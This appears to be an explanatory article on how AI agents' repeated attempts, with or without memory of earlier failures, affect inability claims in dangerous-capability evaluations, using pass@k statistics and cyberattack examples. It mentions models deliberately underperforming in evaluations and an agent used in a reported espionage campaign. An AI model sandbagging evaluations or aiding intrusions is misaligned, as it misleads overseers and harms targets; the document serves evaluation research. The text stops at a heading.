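# Retries that learn from failure and independent repeated attempts by AI agents

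## Repeated attempts and claims that a model is unable

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser. At each step of a task, the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model receives the result. The model's choice of words is partly random, so the same agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on another with nothing changed. People therefore run agents more than once, either starting each run from scratch or giving the agent a record of what went wrong last time.

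The choice matters for AI safety when developers or outside evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities. They give an agent a task that stands in for something harmful, run it from scratch repeatedly and count the successes. They treat a low count as evidence that the model is unable to do the harmful thing. But someone who wants to do the harmful thing has no reason to start from scratch each time, and could let the agent learn from its failures.

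### Where inability claims come from

An *inability claim* is a claim that a model cannot achieve a given harmful result, used to argue that a system is safe. Such claims usually form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Safety cases long predate modern AI; Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

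*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the practice to advanced AI and sorted the available arguments into four kinds, illustrated with a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber may be in jail (control), the robber may be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness), the head of the security service may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference), or the robber may be an infant who cannot walk yet (inability). An inability argument needs no safeguards, because it claims that the model would be harmless even if its developer published it and removed every restriction.

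Asking a model to build a weapon would be an unsafe way to check this, so Clymer and colleagues propose an indirect test. A red team (experts who play the attacker) lists the strategies that could lead to the harm, then designs *proxy tasks*, safe exercises chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real strategies either. The developer runs the model on these tasks, both before and after fine-tuning it (training it further on worked examples), and reports that it fails. This failure supports the claim that the model is unable to cause the harm only if the fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has, the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding strategies, and the model stays incapable after release, even as it learns or people modify it.

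Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the scheme to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They define inability as the system not being capable of something "even absent any safeguards". They start with the broad claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down until they reach a claim that a test can settle. To do this, they use risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. For example, a technical non-expert might use the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They advise testing at least the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model too weak for those is unlikely to be a serious concern in others.

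The template's proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the player has to find a hidden string of characters, the flag, in a target system. Each suite of challenges has a threshold, which evaluators have ideally calibrated by testing people. The claim holds if the model's help does not bring the non-expert up to the level of the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The argument ultimately rests on how often the flag was found.

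Each step back up from that result is an inference, and Goemans and colleagues list ways it can fail. The important one for repeated attempts is under-elicitation, where evaluators get the model to show less capability than it has. They attribute this either to too little effort on prompts, tools and extra training, or to a model that underperforms on purpose. An evaluator who only runs the agent from scratch, while attackers let it build on its failures, has under-elicited through too little effort, even if every run was clean and every score correct.

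The premise about learning after release has the same gap. Clymer and colleagues describe a system that at first cannot develop biological weapons but infers missing steps after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Reading notes on a failed run is a far smaller kind of learning and doesn't change the model itself, but it does happen during deployment. Clymer and colleagues suggest covering such gaps with a margin of safety, where the developer shows that the model fails even at easier versions of the task. The width of that margin should then depend on how much an agent could improve by using notes.

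The number and kind of retries matter little for a model that gets nowhere near the harmful result. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected that early safety cases would rest on inability, and that developers would eventually need other arguments as capabilities grew. Some models fall between these two stages and occasionally succeed at a proxy task. For them, the number and kind of retries largely determine whether a low success rate is reassuring.

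### Attempts, sessions and campaigns

An *attempt* is one run of an agent at a task, from the task's starting state until the agent succeeds, gives up or exhausts its budget. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this a "trial". *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up the training of agents, uses typical rules for counting attempts. It counts mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets as failures, and reruns an attempt only when the testing infrastructure is at fault. The *per-attempt success rate* is the share of single attempts, each started fresh, that succeed.

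A *verifier* is whatever shows the agent or its operator that an attempt has succeeded, such as the check on the submitted flag in a capture-the-flag exercise. Real attackers often don't need to build one. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that a successful intrusion is usually obvious to the intruder, who now has access or can read something that was hidden.

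The *scaffold* is the prompts, tools, memory and control code built around a model to make it an agent. As Anthropic stresses, a test score always reflects the model and the scaffold together, so "the model cannot do this" is shorthand for "the model did not do this in the scaffolds we tried". Anthropic also says that with the strongest models, zero successes over many trials most often means that the task is broken. Since memory is part of the scaffold, whoever builds the scaffold decides whether the agent carries anything over from one failure to the next.

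A *session* is one continuous run of an agent. By default, nothing carries over to the next session except what the agent or its operator deliberately stored. The blurb for Anthropic's developer workshop *Agents that remember* (2026) opens with this complaint. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and Anthropic's engineers wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that most complex projects do not fit within that limit. A long attempt may therefore take several sessions. Several attempts may also fit in one session, even a short one.

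A *campaign* is a series of attempts by one actor at one goal, together with whatever the actor keeps between them. If the actor keeps nothing and every attempt starts from the same state, the attempts are *independent*. A *failure-informed retry* is an attempt that starts with information from earlier failed attempts at the same goal, whether the operator supplied it or the agent stored it.

Suppose a ring of twenty keys hangs beside a locked door, and one of them fits. Someone who writes down each key that failed has a one in twenty chance on the first try, one in nineteen on the second, and one in eighteen on the third, and will open the door by the twentieth try at the latest. At an identical door, twenty strangers each try one key at random, without learning which keys have already failed. Each stranger has a one in twenty chance. Because several of them can pick the same wrong key,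 the chance that any of them gets in is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20).

Someone who watched only the first tries at the two doors would see no difference between them. Keeping notes can also do harm. If the right key sticks a little and the person crosses it off, all of that person's later tries will fail, whereas a stranger might try the key again and jiggle it.

### The line that empties the memory

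In an evaluation, one line of code can determine whether an agent's repeated attempts are independent or learn from earlier failures. Wei and colleagues write out the loop that runs a cybersecurity agent. The version below simplifies it in plain words and adds a separate step for resetting the target, which they leave implicit. The evaluator allows at most *k* attempts of at most *N* steps each.

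```
solved = no
attempt = 0
while not solved and attempt < k:
    return the target to its starting state
    memory = empty
    step = 0
    while not solved and step < N:
        action = agent(task, memory)
        result = target(action)
        solved = verifier(result)
        add action and result to memory
        step = step + 1
    attempt = attempt + 1
```

The inner loop is a single attempt. Within it, the agent learns from its mistakes because every action and result goes into memory and shapes its next choice. When the outer loop starts a new attempt, the line "memory = empty" erases all of this, so the new attempt can't use anything learned in earlier ones.

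For a failure-informed retry, take that line out of the outer loop and run it once, before the first attempt:

```
memory = empty
while not solved and attempt < k:
    return the target to its starting state
    step = 0
    (the inner loop as before)
```

Retries with memory and independent attempts use the same model, tools, verifier and step budget, and both start the first attempt with an empty memory. A per-attempt success rate measured from fresh starts therefore applies to the first attempt of any campaign, but it is only a guess for the second attempt of a campaign with memory.

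Real systems seldom keep the whole memory, because it soon grows too long for the model to read, and information from earlier attempts can also reach later ones in other ways. Wei and colleagues also test a method that starts each run with an empty memory but has the model read the latest failed run and rewrite the task prompt for the next one. Each attempt then depends on earlier ones, so, as Wei and colleagues note, the standard formula for pass@*k*, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, no longer applies.

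Most published evaluations reset the agent between attempts. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations of cyber ability, including reports by OpenAI and Anthropic on their own models and a joint report by the British and American AI safety institutes. Five of the seven gave the agent repeated attempts, between 3 and 30 per task, but none of the seven used failed attempts to refine the prompt for the next one. This practice has continued in tests of ordinary coding ability. The protocol in *ThunderSync* calls for three attempts per task, restarts both the environment and the agent's history each time, and passes no feedback between attempts.

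There are good reasons to keep attempts separate, since doing so gives a clean average and allows models to be compared. Anthropic advises developers to start every trial from a clean environment because leftovers distort the score. On some tasks in its own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the code's version history, which contained traces of earlier trials. Such traces contaminate a measurement of the per-attempt success rate and have to be removed, but they are closer to a hint when the aim is to find out what an attacker could do with the model, since an attacker would leave them there on purpose.

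### The attacker as the person with notes

Security professionals have long described their most serious opponents as persistent. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *advanced persistent threat* as an adversary with expertise and resources that pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period and adapts to defenders' efforts to resist it. Adapting in this way requires the adversary to remember which earlier attempts failed.

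Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which Claude kept its working context across sessions over several days. Claude also wrote running records of the work, so the operators could resume after an interruption without reconstructing what had happened. This is evidence that attackers' agents keep notes, but it does not show how much the notes helped, because nobody ran the same operation without them.

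Even an attacker without a state's resources can give an agent memory, because Anthropic sells it as a product feature. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stored as files that outlast the session, and *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a scheduled process called "dreaming", which searches past sessions for patterns such as recurring mistakes. Goemans and colleagues suggest that limited elicitation may be enough when the attacker in the risk model is unsophisticated. That advice is reasonable for techniques that take skill or special data, but less convincing for memory, which an unsophisticated attacker can get ready-made.

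Not every real attacker makes twenty attempts. Some try once and move on, and some targets don't allow that many tries. Wei and colleagues give the example of a login page that locks the account after several failures, and they set *k*, the number of attempts, to one for such targets. Where a target does permit retries, they see strong reasons for an attacker to continue, because success is easy to recognise and can pay very well.

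An evaluator who has measured a per-attempt success rate therefore has to work out the chance of at least one success over a campaign. The usual calculation assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. If the agent's notes from earlier attempts help it, the result is too low, and a claim of inability based on it is weaker than it looks. The result can also be too high, because notes may mislead the agent or the target may shut it out. An average of 5 percent could even come from an agent that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the other nineteen, in which case further fresh attempts add nothing.

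## Cumulative success when attempts are independent

The chance that a campaign succeeds at least once is easiest to find from the chance that every attempt fails. Suppose an agent has a per-attempt success rate of *p* on some task, so that one attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case the campaign succeeds:

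cumulative success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a success rate of 1 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 18 percent after 20 attempts, 50 percent after 69, 63 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 300. At first, this chance grows almost as fast as the number of attempts times the success rate (*k* times *p*). It grows more slowly later because an earlier attempt is increasingly likely to have succeeded already.

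The *conditional success rate*, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance that attempt number *k* succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed. For independent attempts at a single task, this rate never changes. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the next one still has a 1 percent chance however many have failed before it.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

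Evaluators have to estimate *p* from the agent's *c* successes in *n* runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that putting *c*/*n* into the formula gives a biased answer. For two or more attempts, the result is too low on average because the formula is curved, so overestimates of *p* don't cancel out underestimates.

Their alternative, now the standard estimator, uses only the runs that took place. It calculates the probability that *k* of the *n* runs, drawn at random, would include at least one success.

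pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If an agent succeeded twice in 16 runs, 1,001 of the 1,820 possible sets of four runs contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45 percent. Putting 2/16 into the independence formula gives 41 percent.

The estimator is correct on average, but it gets noisy as *k* approaches *n*. At *k* = *n*, it is 100 percent if any run succeeded and 0 percent otherwise. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give formulas for the standard deviation at *k* = 1 and *k* = *n*. For 16 runs and a true success rate of 12.5 percent, it is about 8 percentage points for pass@1 and 32 for pass@16. Chen and colleagues kept *k* well below *n* by running each problem 200 times and reporting pass@*k* only up to *k* = 100.

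They also found that the best settings depend on how many attempts the agent gets. For one of their models, the best temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A higher temperature helps over many attempts because more varied attempts are less likely to repeat the same mistake. An evaluator who tunes an agent for single attempts and then extrapolates may therefore understate what it could do in a hundred.

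### No successes in n runs

For a claim that an agent can't do a task, the most important result is zero successes. The estimator then gives 0 percent for every *k* up to *n*, which is easy to mistake for stronger evidence of inability than it is. An agent with a 1 percent success rate has an 82 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row, but a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

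It is more useful to ask how high *p* could be before the failures became surprising. The usual threshold is 5 percent, so the upper bound is the value of *p* at which *n* straight failures would happen 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 14 percent for 20 failures and close to 3/*n* for larger *n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety evaluations and finds that it takes 299 clean trials to rule out a 1 percent rate and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1 percent.

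If the true rate is exactly at the bound and an attacker makes *n* further attempts, the chance that they all fail is again (1 − p)^n, which is 5 percent by construction. The attacker therefore has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This holds for any *n*, so even a thousand failures in a row cannot exclude a 95 percent chance of success over the next thousand attempts.

| Failures observed, no successes | Upper bound on *p* | Chance of success in 20 further attempts, at the bound | Chance of success in 100 further attempts, at the bound |
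|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 95% | over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

To bring the limit for a 20-attempt campaign down to 5 percent, an evaluator would need about 1,170 failures and no successes, or 58 failures for each attempt the attacker might make. These calculations apply to an agent that learns nothing between attempts and starts each one from the beginning. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds for campaigns in which a failure erases only part of the agent's progress.

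A 95 percent chance can be unlikely even if a result cannot exclude it. Someone who began by treating every value of *p* as equally plausible would, after 20 failures, put the chance of a success in 20 more attempts at 49 percent. Someone with good reason to think the task far beyond the model would put it much lower, but that estimate would depend largely on that reason.

Kaur defends clean results on similar grounds, arguing that they are strong evidence about some rates and almost none about others. A clean result over 520 trials is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5 percent as if it is 1 percent. But it is only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent, so it does little to distinguish those two rates.

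Evaluations of long tasks often have far fewer than 520 runs. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ten attempts at a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network, and it completed the intrusion in two of them. An agent with a true success rate of 20 percent would fail all ten attempts about one time in nine, and its evaluators would then report a success rate of zero.

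The meaning of a reported zero also depends on what was counted. An audit of developers' reports in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs at one task, while Anthropic's was a count of challenges, with 30 attempts at each. Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. If an agent fails all 30 attempts at each of ten challenges, the 300 failures put its average success rate below about 1 percent, but its rate on any one challenge could still be 9.5 percent, because it made only 30 attempts there. A "0 percent" reported without a count doesn't support any bound, and it may even be a small number rounded down.

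### When tasks differ in difficulty

So far *p* has been the success rate on one task. Evaluations usually report an average over many tasks, and putting that average into the formula overestimates cumulative success.

Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of success per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half. Within 20 attempts per task, it will solve nearly all of the easier half and none of the rest, or about 49 percent of the total, and further attempts can't raise this above 50 percent. Applying the formula to the agent's average success rate of 10 percent gives 88 percent.

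Whenever tasks differ, the error is in this direction, because many of the successes behind the average would fall on tasks the agent has already solved. The conditional success rate for the whole set therefore falls over repeated attempts. In the example, it drops from 10 percent on the first attempt to 1.9 percent on the eleventh, because nearly all the tasks still unsolved after ten attempts are impossible. The agent is no worse on its eleventh attempt than on its first. A test of whether notes from failed attempts help has to account for this, or the notes will look useless when the remaining tasks are just harder.

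Success rates vary at least this much between tasks in real tests. Chen and colleagues print three programming problems that their model solved on 90, 17 and 0.5 percent of attempts. With ten attempts at each problem, the average chance of success is 63 percent, whereas a calculation from the average single-attempt rate of 36 percent gives 99 percent. In a recent cyber example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model succeeded on 63 percent of Easy challenges, 30 percent of Medium ones, 39 percent of Hard ones and no Elite ones.

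The 88 percent figure overestimates the share of tasks solved, but an attacker usually has one goal and may be free to pick the easiest of several. In the half-and-half example, an attacker who picks a task from the easier half has a 99 percent chance of success within 20 attempts, which is higher than even that overestimate. An inability claim therefore needs a success rate for each task as well as the average.

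### Power laws and forecasts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how success rates rise with repeated independent attempts, running models up to 10,000 times per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems on a single attempt and 7.1 percent within 10,000. The rate rose more than 300-fold, but applying the independence formula to the average single-attempt success rate predicts about 86 percent. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9 percent on a single attempt and 56 percent within 250, while the formula predicts practically all of them.

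Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved in *k* attempts often followed an *exponentiated power law*, exp(a·k^b), with *a* and *b* both negative. The share rises quickly at first, then more and more slowly. Wei and colleagues saw similar diminishing returns when they gave a cybersecurity agent up to ten attempts per task.

This was puzzling because the chance that all k attempts at a single problem fail, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that models are trained to refuse. The power law appears only in the average across tasks, because of a tail of very hard ones.

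Suppose the tasks' success rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). Halving that share takes roughly twice as many attempts. On a single task with a 50 percent success rate, by contrast, each extra attempt halves the chance that the task is still unsolved.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. If the density of tasks near *p* = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1) for some positive *b*, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−b) when *k* is large. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. They also explain an exception, in which the failure rate of attacks on one version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, fell faster than any power law because every harmful request got through within the permitted number of attempts and there was no tail of very hard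 requests.

Kazdan and colleagues show that the common way to extrapolate such a curve, say from 16 runs per task to 1,000, does badly and can even predict success rates above 100 percent. It fits a straight line through the logarithms, but the points all come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and a power law may only hold at values of *k* larger than anyone measured. They instead assume that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit it directly to the counts and do extra runs on the hardest tasks. Their forecasts came closest to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. They state that the method excludes retries that depend on earlier attempts.

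Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that *n* runs per task generally determine pass@*k* only up to *k* = *n*, even with an unlimited number of tasks. Different mixtures of easy and hard tasks can produce the same success counts over *n* runs but different success rates over more attempts. For a Llama model on mathematics problems, exact knowledge of the results of 16 runs per problem would narrow the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts only to between 0.003 and 7.6 percent. Data from 10,000 runs put the share at 3.1 percent. Assuming that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution narrows the range, but the assumption can be wrong. On a set of school arithmetic problems with one very hard item, estimates based on it understated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 85.

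Singh and Singh also give a rough bound that holds however difficulty is spread across tasks. If a share *q* of tasks is unsolved after *n* attempts, the share unsolved after a larger number *k* lies between q^(k/n) and *q*. It is at the lower end if all tasks are equally hard, and at the upper end if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. If 90 percent of tasks are unsolved after 16 attempts, anywhere from 0.1 to 90 percent could be unsolved after 1,000, so a developer arguing that a model is safe cannot simply assume the higher figure.

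### What a flat curve means

Sometimes the pass@*k* curve barely rises. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged agent 16 times on each of 40 tasks that required it to exploit real software vulnerabilities. With the model Qwen3-235B, the agent solved 14.7 percent of the tasks at *k* = 1 and 15.0 percent at both *k* = 4 and *k* = 16. It therefore solved six tasks on about 98 percent of runs and never solved the other 34.

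Given the flat stretch, a few more attempts of the same kind would probably be wasted, but the 34 tasks may still be possible for the agent. If each had a success rate of 0.5 percent, 544 straight failures would still happen about 7 percent of the time, and the agent would solve nearly all of the tasks within a thousand attempts at each. Even much longer tests can't rule out a small success rate. In the data that Singh and Singh used, a Llama model failed 87 of 140 programming problems on all 10,000 runs, but its success rate on any one of those problems could still be as high as about 0.03 percent.

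Fan and colleagues call pass@16 the empirical ceiling of pure sampling. This ceiling applies only to one model in one scaffold that starts fresh on each attempt. An agent that revised its own scaffold after failed attempts surpassed it with the same number of runs.

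## How learning from failure raises the chance on each attempt

An agent that learns from its failures has no single success rate to put into the independence formula, because its fifth attempt may be better than its first. The calculation needs the conditional success rate of every attempt instead, written hₖ for attempt number *k*. A campaign fails only if each attempt in turn fails, so

cumulative success = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₖ)

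If every rate equals *p*, this reduces to the formula for independent attempts. If the first three rates are 10, 20 and 30 percent, all three attempts fail with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, so the campaign succeeds about 50 percent of the time. With three independent attempts at 10 percent each, it would succeed about 27 percent of the time.

Fresh runs measure only the first of these rates, h₁. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) works out the simplest case where this matters, in which the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every attempt after a failure with probability p₁:

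cumulative success = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(k − 1)

Suppose an agent gets 20 attempts at a task and has a 5 percent chance of succeeding on the first (p₀). If its chance on each later attempt (p₁) is also 5 percent, it has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That chance rises to 87 percent if learning doubles p₁ to 10 percent, and falls to 35 percent if the failures confuse the agent and p₁ drops to 2 percent. An evaluator who ran only fresh attempts would report 5 percent in all three cases.

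In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a coding agent fixed real Python bugs on 268 of 449 first attempts, or 60 percent. When it retried the 181 failures, it fixed 29.8 percent with no memory of the failed attempt and between 35 and 40 percent with some memory of it. This suggests that memory helps. Both retry rates are below 60 percent because the tasks left unsolved by first attempts are harder, so retries with memory should be compared with plain retries.

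The same problem arises within a single run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an older coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have misled the agent, or the code may just have been hard to edit. We can't determine which from these two figures.

### Ruling out what failed

Memory can raise the conditional success rate by stopping the agent from repeating a mistake. Someone who crosses off failed keys on the ring of twenty has a *k*/20 chance of getting in within *k* tries. After ten tries, that chance is 50 percent, compared with 40 percent for ten strangers who each pick a key at random. After twenty, the gap widens to 100 percent against 64 percent.

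Crossing off failed options multiplies the cumulative chance of success by at most 1.58, however many equally likely options there are, and it gets close to that only when there are about as many tries as options. With 20 tries at a thousand options, the chance is 2.00 percent with a list of failures and 1.98 percent without one. A list saves more tries when the goal is near certainty. With 20 options, a 95 percent chance of success takes 19 tries with a list and 59 without.

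Remembering earlier guesses has an added benefit when some options are more likely than others. *Tail exponents of conditional guesswork via the method of types* (2026) explains that if every guess gets an immediate yes or no, the best strategy is to go from the most likely option to the least likely. This requires a record of earlier guesses. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) describes an "oblivious" guesser, who can't keep track of earlier guesses and draws each new one from the same distribution.

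Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a password is the factory default, and otherwise it is equally likely to be any of 50 other words. A guesser who remembers earlier guesses can try the default first and then a new word each time, which gives a 69 percent chance of success within 20 guesses. A guesser without memory who always tries the default never gets beyond 50 percent. The best strategy without memory is to choose at random, trying the default about a fifth of the time. This gives a 63 percent chance within 20 guesses, but only 11 percent on the first. Without memory, attempts can vary only through randomness, such as sampling at a higher temperature.

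In this example, the guesser with the list has a 50 percent chance of success on the first guess. If that guess fails, the chance on the second is 2 percent, even though the list is helping. A falling success rate therefore doesn't prove that memory is useless.

Ruling out an approach after it fails is right only if the failure was conclusive, and for an agent it often isn't, because the same approach may fail once and work the next time. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) gives a two-attempt formula which implies that switching after a failure is better than repeating the approach if the alternatives have a higher average success rate. If an agent starts with an approach that works 10 percent of the time and the alternative works 30 percent of the time, its chance of succeeding within two attempts is 37 percent if it switches and 19 percent if it stays. If it starts with the better approach, its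 chance is 51 percent if it stays and still 37 percent if it switches.

Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, measured how much eliminating failed options helps in a small artificial workflow. A program has to complete eight operations, each with four or eight candidate actions, only one of which is correct. A wrong choice returns an error and changes nothing else. The run ends when the program exceeds its total allowance of errors. One program guesses at random with replacement, so it may repeat a mistake. The other remembers which candidates have failed at the current operation and eliminates them.

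| Errors allowed | Runs completed, guessing with replacement | Runs completed, eliminating failed candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05% | 0% |
| 8 | 1.27% | 6.54% |
| 56 | 78.56% | 100% |

With two errors allowed, both programs nearly always fail before the list can help. With 56 allowed, the program with the list can't fail, because each of the eight operations takes at most seven wrong guesses. It also finishes sooner, after about 28 actions on average, compared with about 43 for the program without a list.

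The fivefold gain at eight errors exceeds the limit of 1.58 for a single choice because each run contains eight choices with separate feedback, and the small gains on each one multiply. The gain also depends heavily on the number of candidates per operation. By Anand and colleagues' exact formulas, elimination should complete 13.6 percent of runs with four candidates, and sampling with replacement 2.7 percent. With eight candidates, both figures are below 0.1 percent.

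These guessers are short programs that use their own lists without error, and their wrong guesses happen within a single run. The experiment therefore shows the value of perfect elimination, which a language model may not achieve. It also shows that tracking some of the hidden values that determine the right candidates helps more than keeping a list of mistakes. A program that tracked two of these values and also eliminated failed candidates completed 44.63 percent of runs with eight errors allowed.

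### Keeping progress

Many harmful tasks have stages that an attacker must pass in order, such as getting into a network, finding a password and reaching the machine that holds the data. Suppose a task has five stages and the agent has a 30 percent chance of passing each one. An attempt that starts from the beginning has a 0.24 percent chance of passing all five (0.3^5). Twenty independent attempts have a 4.7 percent chance of at least one success.

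If every stage passed stays passed, each attempt starts at the first unsolved stage and continues until the agent fails. The campaign succeeds if the agent passes five stages before its twentieth failure, which has an 89 percent chance of happening. An agent that started over each time would need about 900 attempts to have the same chance.

The conditional success rate rises because later attempts have fewer stages left to complete, even though the agent does not get better at any individual stage. An agent with one stage remaining has a 30 percent chance of finishing, over a hundred times its chance at the start. Averaged over campaigns that have not yet succeeded, the rate rises from 0.24 percent on the first attempt to 11 percent on the tenth and 18 percent on the twentieth.

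The gain from keeping progress grows with the length of the task and has no fixed ceiling, unlike the gain from elimination. A five-stage task takes 412 attempts on average if each attempt starts from scratch, and about 13 if each keeps earlier progress. For a ten-stage task, the averages are about 169,000 and 24. So for long tasks, a tiny success rate per attempt is very weak evidence about what repeated attempts that keep progress could achieve.

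The calculation assumes that the agent can reliably replay the stages it knows. It might have left itself a way back in or written down the exact commands that worked. But the target may have changed since, or the commands may work only some of the time. If each known stage replays successfully 90 percent of the time, the chance of success within 20 attempts falls from 89 to 76 percent. If passing a known stage is as hard as it was the first time, the record doesn't help and the chance is back to 4.7 percent.

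It also assumes that stages are equally likely to fail and that they fail independently. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives some evidence on both assumptions from coding agents that worked through chains of 20 linked requests. For each of ten models, a constant failure rate per request, compounded over 20 requests, predicted the share of flawless first attempts to within three percentage points. Multiplying stage rates therefore describes the average chain fairly well.

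It describes any one chain poorly, because some requests were harder than others. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6 percent of the time, against 5.4 percent if the positions had been independent. Repeated attempts at the same chain were also far from independent. The models completed 39 to 67 percent of chains per attempt. If all chains were equally hard, they would have completed at least 98 percent within eight attempts, but they completed only 60 to 84 percent. An agent that keeps its progress reaches the hard stage sooner and can spend all its remaining attempts there, but the campaign still fails if the agent has no chance at that stage.

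The agent or its operator also has to know which stages it has really passed. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses a loop that retries each step up to *R* times, keeps the first result that a checker accepts and builds the next step on it. If the checker rejects each try with probability ρ, and a share α of the results it accepts are wrong, then a step goes right with probability

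(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)

More retries bring the first factor closer to 1 but don't affect the second. If a tenth of accepted results are wrong, at most 59 percent of five-step tasks end with every step correct (0.9^5), however many retries the agent gets. A fresh attempt would at least discard the wrong result. An attacker can often avoid this problem because it is clear when a step has worked, such as when a password opens an account.

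### Getting better at the task

An agent can also become more skilled without ruling anything out or finishing any part of the task. It might learn how a piece of software reports errors, or that it tends to run out of time. This improvement is convenient to model using the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), because the odds can keep growing without the chance exceeding 100 percent.

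Suppose an agent starts with a 1 percent chance of success, or odds of 1 to 99, and each failure raises the odds by a quarter. If all earlier attempts have failed, its chance of success is 7 percent on the tenth attempt and 41 percent on the twentieth. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 95 percent, compared with 18 percent without learning.

The growth rate of a quarter is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

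| Change in the odds after each failure | Cumulative success after 10 attempts | Cumulative success after 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Down by 10% | 6% | 8% |
| None | 10% | 18% |
| Up by 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Up by 10% | 15% | 43% |
| Up by 25% for the first five failures, then none | 21% | 42% |
| Up by 25% | 28% | 95% |

After five attempts, the agent whose odds grow by a quarter has succeeded in 8 percent of campaigns, and the agent that learns nothing has succeeded in 5 percent. Telling them apart with a test this short would take hundreds of campaigns.

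*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, the study of Python bugs, gives a rough idea of how much one failure can help. Compared with a plain retry, remembering the failure multiplied the odds of a fix by about 1.3 to 1.55, depending on what the agent remembered. That is more than the increase of a quarter in the example. But the improvement was 10 to 18 extra fixes among 181 failures, so luck may account for part of it, and the figure is for a single retry. The agent may learn much less from a second or third failure than from the first, in which case the row where learning stops after five failures is more realistic than the last row.

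If the odds of success fall after each failure, even unlimited attempts may not guarantee success. In general, an agent is sure to succeed eventually only if the sum of its chances on each attempt, given that all earlier attempts failed, grows without limit. Any constant chance above zero meets this condition, however small it is. But if the odds start at 1 to 99 and fall by a tenth after each failure, the sum stays limited, and the agent has less than a 10 percent chance of ever succeeding, no matter how many times it tries.

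### Why free memory cannot hurt an ideal agent

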